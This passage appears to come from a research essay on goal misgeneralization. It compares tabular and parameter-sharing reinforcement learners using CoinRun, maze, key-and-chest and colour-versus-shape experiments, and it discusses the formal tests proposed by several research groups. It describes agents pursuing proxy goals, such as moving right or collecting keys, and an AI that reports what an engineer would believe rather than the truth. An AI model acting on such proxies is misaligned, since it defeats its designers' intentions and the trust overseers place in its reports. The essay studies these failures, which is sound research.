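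Sceptics in that discussion asked what the counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. They also pointed to CoinRun, where putting the coin in random places in a few percent of training levels was enough to make the agent seek it. An enormous number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned none of them. A defender of the counting argument replied that the unwanted ways of generalizing would still far outweigh the wanted ones on any reasonable weighting. The sceptics answered that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that image classifiers and language assistants don't work.

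In the discussion below the 2026 post, its author takes the middle position that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how training works. The author compares it to counting DNA sequences. Very few of the sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but natural selection produces legs easily. This seems right for goal misgeneralization. In the five cells, the update rule, the features and the starting values determine the outcome, so a count is useful only when it reflects them.

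Belrose and Pope also question whether training needs to settle on one goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's usual surroundings, small black dots are nearly always flies, so natural selection could not have favoured frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Belrose and Pope regard goals as summaries of behaviour, and think it is enough for a system to behave well in all the situations it is likely to meet.

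This removes some of the ambiguity. "Go right" and "go to cell 5" require the same moves in every state of the five-cell world, so it doesn't matter which one describes the agent. But "go right" and "go to the coin" differ once the coin moves. If the agent is likely to encounter such states, the ambiguity matters in practice even if goals are only summaries of behaviour.

### A lemma about capable agents

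Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is mainly about how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including about things its developers cannot check. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label in training is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The two predictions differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

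Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that gives a policy for each possible distribution of circumstances. An agent is robustly capable with respect to a goal on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal for that goal on each of them. Training is ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The goals diverge substantially if, on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal performs very poorly on the first.

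Their Lemma 1 concerns a training procedure that may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. By the lemma, this procedure may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one.

The proof considers an agent that is robustly capable with respect to the divergent goal on all distributions. By ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal in training, so the procedure may produce it. By divergence, there is a new distribution on which it does very badly on the intended goal while remaining optimal for the divergent one. If the intended goal is "go to the coin" and the divergent goal is "go right", this agent always goes right.

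The lemma does not extend to an agent that learns a table over full states, with values starting at zero and ties broken at random. This agent is robustly capable in training, since it goes right whenever the coin is in cell 5. But the proof requires an agent that remains capable in all the new situations, and tabular learning does not provide that capability. With the coin in cell 1, the trained agent moves at random, which is optimal neither for going to the coin nor for going right.

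The lemma also requires the training procedure to be indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The developers of a table know its starting values and update rule, so they can work out what it will do in every state it has not visited. With a neural network they usually know much less about how it will behave in new states, and the lemma gives them reason not to assume that good behaviour in training will continue. The lemma doesn't establish how likely the proxy is, because that depends on which capable agents their training method tends to produce.

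## What counts as competent pursuit of a proxy

When the coin is in cell 1, a tabular agent that always breaks ties to the right makes the same moves as the two-weight learner with c = 2. Whether either shows goal misgeneralization depends on what counts as competent pursuit of a goal. Langosco and colleagues judge this from the agent's path alone, while Shah and colleagues also consider how easily someone could retrain the agent to do what its designers wanted. The two tests give different results for some tabular agents.

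### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues borrow their test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which sets out to formalize a distinction drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We usually explain a falling stone by physics and an animal by its beliefs and goals. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues describe a system either as a "device", by giving a rule from its inputs to its outputs, or as an "agent", by giving a goal that it optimizes. Any system can be described both ways, so the test compares how well each description predicts its behaviour.

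A system counts as an agent if a goal describes its behavior more simply than its mechanism does, however it works inside. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A table can be an agent too. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule for switching the heating on is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature.

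Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what an agent did in one episode. The test compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first line sums over possible goals, each written as a reward function R. The prior η_agt(R) is the probability of R before any behaviour is seen, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the trajectory τ. The second line does the same for devices, where a device d is any fixed rule for choosing actions. Each sum is called a mixture.

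By the definition of Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The goal it seems to pursue can then be inferred from

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

An agent can pursue a proxy competently without being perfect. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a system takes 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough. The test still firmly classifies it as an agent, because few rules without a goal would have got it to the balloon at all.

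### Four kinds of path in a grid

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid with four possible moves. The state consists of the agent's position and the goal's position. They generated four kinds of trajectory:

- In-distribution: the goal is in its usual place, and the agent takes the shortest path to it from a random start.
- Goal misgeneralization: the goal is somewhere else, but the agent takes the shortest path to the usual place.
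- Capability failure: the agent starts at a random position and moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the one route it has memorized, it follows that route to the goal.
- Robust: the goal is at a random position, and the agent takes the shortest path to it.

The agent mixture gave every accessible square an equal prior probability of being the goal. A device's only input was the type of cell ahead of it in the direction of its last move. In the results below, lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

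| Trajectory | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the capability failure from the other three, but by a much smaller margin than the one by which it identifies the agents. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so neither description predicts the random walk better than guessing. The device description fits better only because the agent description does slightly worse than guessing.

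Langosco and colleagues built each kind of trajectory to match the behaviour it was meant to represent, and no learner produced any of them. The check therefore validates the measure but doesn't compare tables with networks. The capability-failure trajectories resemble the behaviour of an agent that uses a table over full states and has learned a single route, but that resemblance comes from how the paths were generated.

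The paper also acknowledges that the definition is hard to use outside small environments. It needs a sensible prior over goals, and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

### The test in a row of five cells

The five-cell world is small enough to work out the probabilities by hand. Let the possible goals be "go to the coin" and "go right", with a prior probability of ½ each. Following Orseau and colleagues, suppose that an agent makes the best move for its goal with probability 1 − ε and errs with probability ε, where every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If m of the T moves in a trajectory are the best ones for a goal, an agent with that goal produces it with probability

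∫ (1 − ε)ᵐ εᵀ⁻ᵐ dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T.

A device stores its last move and detects whether the next cell in that direction is empty, holds the coin or is blocked by the wall. Each combination of last move and state of the next cell is a separate context. The first step has no previous move, so it is its own context. p_dev(τ) is the product over all contexts of l! r! / (l + r + 1)!, where l and r are the numbers of times the device went left and right in that context.

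For an agent that always goes right from cell 3, p_agt is 1/(T + 1) and p_dev is 1/[4(T − 1)]. Their ratio is

p_agt / p_dev = 4(T − 1) / (T + 1)

The likelihood ratio of agent to device is 4/3 after two steps and approaches 4 as the system keeps pushing against the wall. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.57 after two steps and never exceeds 0.8. Pushing against the wall is only weak evidence of agency, because a device could also follow the rule "push when there is a wall ahead".

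| Learner, coin in cell 1 | Probability of being an agent after 2 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full-state table, random ties | 0.57 or 0.40, equally often | close to even, varies by episode |
| Full-state table, ties always go right | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Table keyed by the agent's cell | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Two weights, c = 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

A single two-step episode is not enough to distinguish the wandering table from an agent with a goal, because the table makes the same move twice in half of its episodes and then gets the same score as that agent. Averaging over many episodes does separate them, but only narrowly. The logarithm of the ratio averages −0.06 for the wandering table and +0.29 for an agent that always goes right. The average has to be taken over logarithms because the wandering table's plain averages of p_agt and p_dev are both exactly ¼.

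Longer trajectories don't settle the wandering table's case either. In one 14-step episode with seven moves each way, the agent description beat the device description by 1.3 to 1. But the agent it describes errs about half the time, which amounts to having no skill. That description fits a random walk fairly well, and the device description is at a disadvantage because it has to fit five contexts.

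The table keyed by cell, by contrast, looks less like an agent the longer it runs. A rule that depends on what lies ahead can capture its back-and-forth at the wall, but a single error rate cannot. The 0.29 assumes that it pushed against the wall six times and stepped back six times. After 50 steps with the same proportions, the probability that it is an agent is about 0.005.

These verdicts also depend on choices that the definition leaves open. If the device had no observations or memory, it would have only one context, and p_dev would equal p_agt for every trajectory, making going right a borderline case like the thermostat. If these two goals received less than a quarter of the prior, and the rest went to goals that could not explain the trajectory, the agent that always goes right would count as a device forever. The large grid gave much clearer results because a direct route across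 many squares provides enough evidence to overcome a prior spread over hundreds of goals.

The test also cannot identify the agent's goal. With only two moves, every step to the right is the best move for one goal and an error for the other. Since ε can be anything up to 1, the trajectory is equally consistent with an agent that seeks the coin but always errs and one that wants to go right.

### Measuring progress toward the proxy

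*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares behaviour with pure chance instead of with a range of devices. A system's score is how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with a skill level chosen to fit its behaviour, than by guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse choosing between two directions goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of its choices is −0.50 under the best such model and −0.69 under guessing, so its score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

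By this measure, the wandering table scores 0 for "go right", as it should. The two-weight learner and the table that defaults to right each score 0.69 per step. The table keyed by cell scores about 0.06 per step in the long run, since a third of its moves are to the left. The maximum total score grows with the number of choices, so longer problems can provide more evidence of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues face the same ambiguity about direction. The worst possible policy for a goal scores as highly as the best, so the two-weight learner also scores 0.69 per step for "go to the coin". They suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random. With that change, only "go right" has a positive score.

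*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) scores a whole policy by dividing its probability under a more goal-directed sampling method by its probability under a less goal-directed one. One of the paper's sampling methods picks uniformly from all policies, much as a table's random starting values give random actions in states that training never reached.

A simpler check is to measure the agent's return on the suspected proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for their networks to make sure low rewards came from pursuing the proxy rather than from incompetence. They never trained the networks on the proxy's reward. In a game where keys open chests, they had no clear proxy goal to score, so they counted the keys an agent was carrying. The levels that separate the two goals have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting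 them for their own sake.

Suppose each agent in the five cells scores +1 for a step right and −1 for a step left. In the long run, both agents that always go right average 1 per step, the table keyed by cell averages 1/3, and the wandering table averages 0. This score avoids the difficulties with priors and devices, but someone has to guess the proxy first.

Friedl and colleagues require robust capability, which is a much stricter standard, especially if it must hold for every possible change to the environment. In their example, an AI that answers questions about the weather learns that a wind gauge has jammed, so it must stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. None of the five-cell learners could meet this standard. If a fault swapped the left and right controls, an agent robustly capable of reaching the right-hand end would use the other control, but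 these learners would keep choosing the same one.

### Quick tuning

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions in the new situation:

- The model's behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, meaning that one can view it as performing that other task well.
- The model is capable of the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well quickly, relative to training it from scratch. For a large network, tuning might mean changing the prompt or training briefly on a few examples. An agent that competently pursues a proxy but could not easily learn the intended goal meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call its behavior a capability failure.

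This condition rules out a table over full states. Its entries for unvisited states still have their starting values, so tuning it there is the same as training it from scratch. This is true of both the table that defaults to right and the one that wanders. The two tests therefore give different results for the table that defaults to right. Its path passes for an agent's and its reward is low, but it fails the condition on quick tuning. The mirror test also rules this table out, by showing that its preference for going right didn't come from training.

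For an agent that reads its actions from a table, this definition almost directly implies that goal misgeneralization needs shared parameters. Such an agent can be quicker to teach in new states only because of what it learned elsewhere, and a full-state table carries nothing over from one state to another. Anyone who thinks a table can show goal misgeneralization would have to reject the condition on quick tuning or allow some other route from training to new states, such as planning.

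The table keyed by cell also fails, because it has to unlearn its training before it can go to a coin in cell 1.

The two-weight learner narrowly passes. At a step size of 0.1, it needs only one update, from a step to the right with the coin in cell 1, before it goes to the coin at either end of the row. A new learner with zero weights needs two updates, one with the coin at each end, so training saves one update. If the task is only to reach a coin in cell 1, training saves nothing, because the new learner also needs just one update.

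In a world this small, the outcome depends on what counts as tuning. Shah and colleagues call this a "thorny question" in their flight-booking example, where they allow someone to change the three weights directly. If we allow the same for a table, someone could make the full-state table send the agent to a coin in cell 1 by correcting one entry in each of four states, which is hardly more work than changing two weights. The difference is clear only in larger worlds. In a row of 101 cells, with the coin always at the right-hand end in training, the agent must act in 10,000 states that training never reached. The table needs a suitable entry for each of these states, while the linear learner still needs only two suitable weights.

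Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional, and "quickly" has no fixed threshold. Still, their account distinguishes an agent that lacks the skill needed for the intended goal from one that has the skill but uses it for something else, a difference that the agent's path cannot show.

### A decision tree that follows the wall

Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), describes a harder case. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent sees. All states with the same answers reach the same leaf and get the same action, so the tree merges states even though it has no neural network. The case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a way to train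 such trees with PPO.

The agent had to cross a small grid called DistShift to reach a goal while avoiding lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent's policy was a decision tree based on a three-by-three patch of cells in its view. The agent solved the training grid consistently, but the tree's rules showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck. Policies that are harder to inspect behaved the same way.

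Marton and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization, and several facts support that reading. The reward was correct, and following the wall was a proxy that worked perfectly in training. We can read the rule directly from the tree instead of inferring it from a few steps. The tree also avoids lava in new positions, so that skill carried over. Getting stuck need not count against this reading, since the two-weight learner also ends up stuck against a wall after pursuing its proxy as far as it can. The deciding factor is where the agent stops. If only the goal had moved and the agent had walked to the top right corner and stayed there, this would be a clear case of a proxy goal.

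However, the agent in the case study doesn't get around the lava, and the study doesn't score it on any proxy. Shah and colleagues use an agent that gets stuck as their example of a capability failure. Orseau and colleagues tested a system that turned whenever it met a wall, and their method gave a probability of about 1 that it was a device. They remark that a simple reactive rule explains its path better than a desire to avoid walls. The case study's training grid also never changed, so it lacked the diversity that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for robust skills.

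The results of quick tuning are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. After retraining on grids with random positions, the tree solved the new grids. According to Marton, it had now learned to identify the goal and walk into it, which suggests that the original tree lacked a skill it needed, rather than merely using its skills to pursue the wrong goal. The study doesn't compare retraining with training a new tree from scratch, so it cannot show whether the original training helped.

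On this evidence, the result is better described as a capability failure than as goal misgeneralization. The tree applied learned behavior to states it had never visited, as the claim about shared parameters allows, but behavior that leaves the agent stuck halfway is weak evidence of a goal.

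## What trained networks did when the goal moved

The five-cell learners are small enough to solve by hand, but deep networks are not. We learn which goals they pursue in new states by training them, moving the goal and watching where they go. Each experiment's relevance to the claim about shared parameters depends on whether sharing determined which goal the network pursued, or whether the reward and the choice of training levels would explain the result equally well.

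### Moved coins and moved cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. An agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes hits a misplaced coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often the agents would have run into an invisible coin. The agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one. The coin therefore had some influence on them, much as it keeps a weight of 0.2 in the two-weight learner that ends up at the wall.

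The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When only 2% of the levels (about 2,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and they became more reliable still as that percentage rose.

This experiment changed the training levels and kept the network the same, so it is direct evidence that the training signal matters. But two thousand levels cannot cover every combination of layout and coin position, so the correction must also have depended on the agents applying what they learned about coins in those levels to others.

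Results were less encouraging in a maze game, where a mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner does almost as well when the cheese is only a few cells away, which may be why frequent small exceptions helped less here than rare large ones did in CoinRun.

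In a third game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests and needed one key for each. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A likely explanation is that a convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of an image, so it responds to a key in the inventory as it would to a key in the maze. If so, shared parameters extended the proxy goal of collecting keys to keys the agent already had.

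### Through the end wall

Each CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which predicted the return. Training used the critic's predictions to judge whether an action had turned out better than expected. The actor and critic shared a convolutional network that processed the image, and each had its own layers on top.

To find out what the critic had learned to value, Langosco and colleagues averaged its predictions over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they mapped which pixels affected the prediction most, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

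If the actor had the same goal as the critic, the agent should try to reach the end wall and stay there. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. With a shared goal, the agent would stop at the wall or come back after passing through it. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and fell as the agent moved on.

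The agent's actor had therefore learned the proxy "move right", while its critic had learned "be at the wall". Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. One reason may be that they produce different outputs. The actor outputs actions, and moving right was useful nearly everywhere in training, so a general preference for it worked well. The critic predicts how close the reward is, and in training the end wall was a reliable sign of that.

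A longer version of the five-cell world reproduces the disagreement. Add cells 6 and 7 behind the right-hand wall, which is solid in training and permeable at test. The agent gets +1 for arriving at the coin and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Let the critic be a table keyed only by the agent's cell, and let the actor be a single number, its preference for right over left in every state. Training with the coin in cell 5 makes the actor's preference strongly positive and gives the critic these values:

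| Agent's cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Episodes end on arrival in cell 5, so training never raises that cell's value above zero. At test, the coin is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3. The agent moves right, passing through cell 4, which the critic rates highest, and continues to cell 7. The actor and the critic agree in the training states, where they learned from the same rewards, but disagree at test because they generalize differently. The critic reuses each cell's value when the coin moves, while the actor applies one preference to every cell.

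Training could not make separate tables over full states disagree in this way. With enough visits to the training states, the critic's values increase toward the coin and the actor gives the highest probability to moves that lead there. Training does not change either table's entries for the test states. If all entries start at zero, the critic gives every position there the same value and the actor gives both directions the same probability, so the tables do not conflict. Random starting values could produce a conflict, with the critic's highest value in one cell and the actor's most probable moves leading past it, but that conflict would exist before training. The tables can also disagree temporarily in rarely visited states, because they learn at different rates, but further visits correct this.

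This experiment is Langosco and colleagues' strongest evidence against the view that the training signal alone determines the goal. A single agent, trained on one set of levels with one reward, learned two proxies. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing, because the actor is trained to increase the return and the critic to predict it. That difference might have led them to different proxies even with identical layers.

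Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the true values. In the seven-cell row, both are wrong and they disagree, so further learning at test would use the critic's proxy to adjust the actor's. The step from cell 4 to cell 5 now brings no reward, so the critic's error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The resulting update contains no information about the coin in cell 1. It weakens the actor's preference for going right only because the agent has left the cell where the critic predicted a reward.

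### Yellow gems and red lines

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random locations, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line was in the way). They call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. The training reward didn't distinguish between seeking yellow objects and seeking lines, because every goal in training was both.

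Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of this preference and first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks its picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

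They removed this difference by drawing new objects in pure colours and using small mazes without dead ends. A training run now took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

The explanation lies partly in how a computer stores colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid. An agent that relies on the green grid has trouble detecting a red line but easily detects a yellow gem. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and had each choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, though many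 had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Reliance on one grid therefore explains a good part of the preference, but some agents must have learned something else.

These agents had the same network design, reward and kind of maze. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the particular training levels. The reward therefore did not determine which goal an agent learned, and neither did the mere fact that its network shared parameters across states, since every network did.

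Sharing weights across states does explain why a random difference became a consistent preference. In a table with random starting values, the seed sets each unvisited entry separately, which is why the five-cell agent with such a table usually got stuck moving between two cells. A maze agent that relied on one colour channel did so in every maze. Most maze agents also kept their skills, and a trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

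The random seed could also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing only a few agents would probably have missed it.

### How many exceptions a network needs

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that a nearly optimal policy can pursue the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. To test whether networks learn such a policy, they built three games on a 13-by-13 grid and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training draws levels at random from this fixed mixture.

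| Game | Proxy | Share at which standard training avoided the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | go to the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys | about 10% |

CoinRun needed no more than 2%, so designers cannot rely on a single threshold. Feature scale does not predict which games need more exceptions either. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once, to make the dish the easier cue, yet the network needed fewer exceptions than in the corner game. The comparison is imperfect because the cheese and the dish moved around the maze throughout training, while the corner stayed in place.

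The corner-seeking networks misgeneralized despite a large amount of contrary evidence in training. Standard training ran 256 mazes in parallel and used a new batch of levels in each round. If each parallel run used one maze per round, the networks trained on about 1.6 million mazes over 200 million steps. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, that was about 16,000 mazes.

A tabular agent would keep what it learned in these 16,000 mazes, whatever happened in the other 99%. In a network, training on any maze adjusts the same weights, so common mazes can outweigh rare ones. The reward may have made this worse, because a mouse that heads straight for the corner seldom finds cheese elsewhere, so it usually earns nothing in those mazes and has little to learn from.

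Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with two methods based on regret. The first stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The second, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, to produce more high-regret levels. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The researchers used either the agent's best result so far or an exact figure from a path-finding algorithm.

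When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training levels, all the regret-based versions avoided the failure in the corner game. ACCEL with exact regret figures was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. When regret was estimated from the agent's own best results, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely opens every chest by luck in that game, so its best result so far can be far below what is possible, and the method then misses useful levels.

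In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such changes, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels. These results support the view that the training signal matters, since the network design stayed the same and the choice of levels determined whether the network went to the cheese. They do not show what a learner with less sharing would have done with the same levels.

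### What a table would need in the same maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how widely a correction spread by running trained networks in one maze, with the walls and the mouse's starting cell fixed and the cheese in each of 122 positions. Networks trained with more distinguishing levels or a more advanced method succeeded in more of these positions. Parameter sharing spread the correction widely but unevenly, and some networks had blind spots, cheese positions where the mouse did badly although it did well elsewhere.

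The same maze has 123 open cells, counting the mouse's own cell and the 122 others where the cheese could be. The cheese can be in any of the 123 and the mouse in any of the other 122, so a table would have to cover 123 × 122 = 15,006 states. Training with the cheese in the corner covers at most 122 of them. An episode with the cheese somewhere new fills in entries only for that cheese position and the cells the mouse passes through. To find the cheese anywhere from its usual starting cell, the mouse would have to learn a separate route for each cheese position.

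The walls varied between training mazes, however. Each cell had a 25% chance of being a wall, so two random mazes agree on a given cell with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The chance that they agree on all of the roughly 167 cells not holding the mouse or the cheese is less than 1 in 10³⁴. Even if all 1.6 million training mazes had been distinguishing levels, a table over full states would almost certainly have had no learned values for the test mazes, so an agent using it would wander in them.

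In the five-cell world, one episode with the coin in cell 1 was enough to correct the two-weight learner with c = 2. It then went to the coin from all 20 states, including the 12 with the coin in cell 2, 3 or 4, even though it had never seen a coin in those cells. After the same training, a full-state table had no learned preference in any of those 12 states.

Sharing thus makes the network's mistake much cheaper to correct, as well as possible in the first place.

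### Predicting the goal from the training history

Most of these experiments trained an agent once and then moved or replaced the goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on up to two goals in succession and asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. The agents searched small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained 108 agents this way and later added others whose training mazes also contained a worthless object, for a total of 298. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

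The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young estimated a single score per object from three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The reward did not require this order, because it never depended on a choice between two unfamiliar objects.

How strongly the network responded to each feature was one of the two main factors that determined which goal an agent carried over. Networks generally responded more strongly to shape than to colour. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues had favoured colour over shape, so neither preference is a general property of convolutional networks.

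The agent's preferences also depended on what it had learned first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model with ten adjustable numbers per agent, one for each colour and shape. Simulated training moves the numbers in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to pursue its current goal. If the maze contains no second object, the model's value for any other object is

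starting value + share × (rise in the trained goal's value)

This is the same form as the two-weight learner's, where the share was 3/5. Here the share depends on a matrix M of similarities between features, which the researchers fitted to the agents' choices:

share = (x′ · M x) / (x · M x)

The list x marks the trained goal's colour and shape, and x′ marks those of the other object. Their fitted similarities give the following shares:

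| Object | After training on a red cross | After training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 100% | 42% |
| Red diamond | 29% | 100% |
| Blue cross | 63% | −16% |
| Blue diamond | −8% | 42% |

In the model, after training on a red cross, more than twice as much of the rise carries over to a blue cross as to a red diamond. This matches the behaviour of the trained agent, which strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The model fits the agent trained on a red diamond less well. That agent strongly preferred red objects to diamonds, but in the model almost the same share of the rise carries over to a red cross as to a blue diamond.

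The model also accounts for what happens when goals overlap. Training on a red diamond already raises the value of a red cross. If the agent then trains on the red cross, the cross's value has less room to rise, so the values of other crosses rise less too. By the same reasoning, whatever an agent learns first leaves less for later training to change.

The model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 88% of clear cases. This fell to 79% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version based only on the last stage of training did clearly worse, which confirms that earlier goals matter. A version without information about the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

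This is the best available evidence that similarity between situations, as the network processes them, predicts which goal carries over. However, Brown and Young inferred M from behaviour rather than computing it from the network's gradients, so they did not measure the kernel itself. They also used one network design and one training method, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could reverse a preference, but Brown and Young argue that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. It is also often unclear whether an agent's choice was a mistake. For example, if its goal was a red cross, the reward does not determine whether it should prefer a blue cross or a red diamond.

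### A table and a network in the same maze

None of these experiments trained a table alongside a network. They varied the training levels, the order of goals and the random seed, but none changed only the amount of sharing. So they don't prove that sharing is why an agent in this kind of environment pursues a proxy instead of wandering. The update rule is enough to tell us whether a proxy carries over in a table, but we don't know how much sharing a network needs before one does, or whether other aspects of deep reinforcement learning, such as how the agent explores, also play a part.

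The fixed maze with 15,006 states would be small enough for a direct comparison. One could train a full-state table, a network and several learners with intermediate amounts of sharing, such as the soft clusters of Singh and colleagues, until all reliably found cheese in the top left corner. The experimenter would then move the cheese and count how often each agent still went to that corner. A second set of agents would train with the cheese in the opposite corner, as a mirror test. The table's entries should start at zero, with ties broken at random.

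If the claim is right, the tabular agent should reach the old corner no more often than an untrained agent, and at some point as sharing increases, agents should start to reach it more often. The claim is wrong if an agent that reads its actions directly from the entries of a full-state table still heads for whichever corner held the cheese in training.
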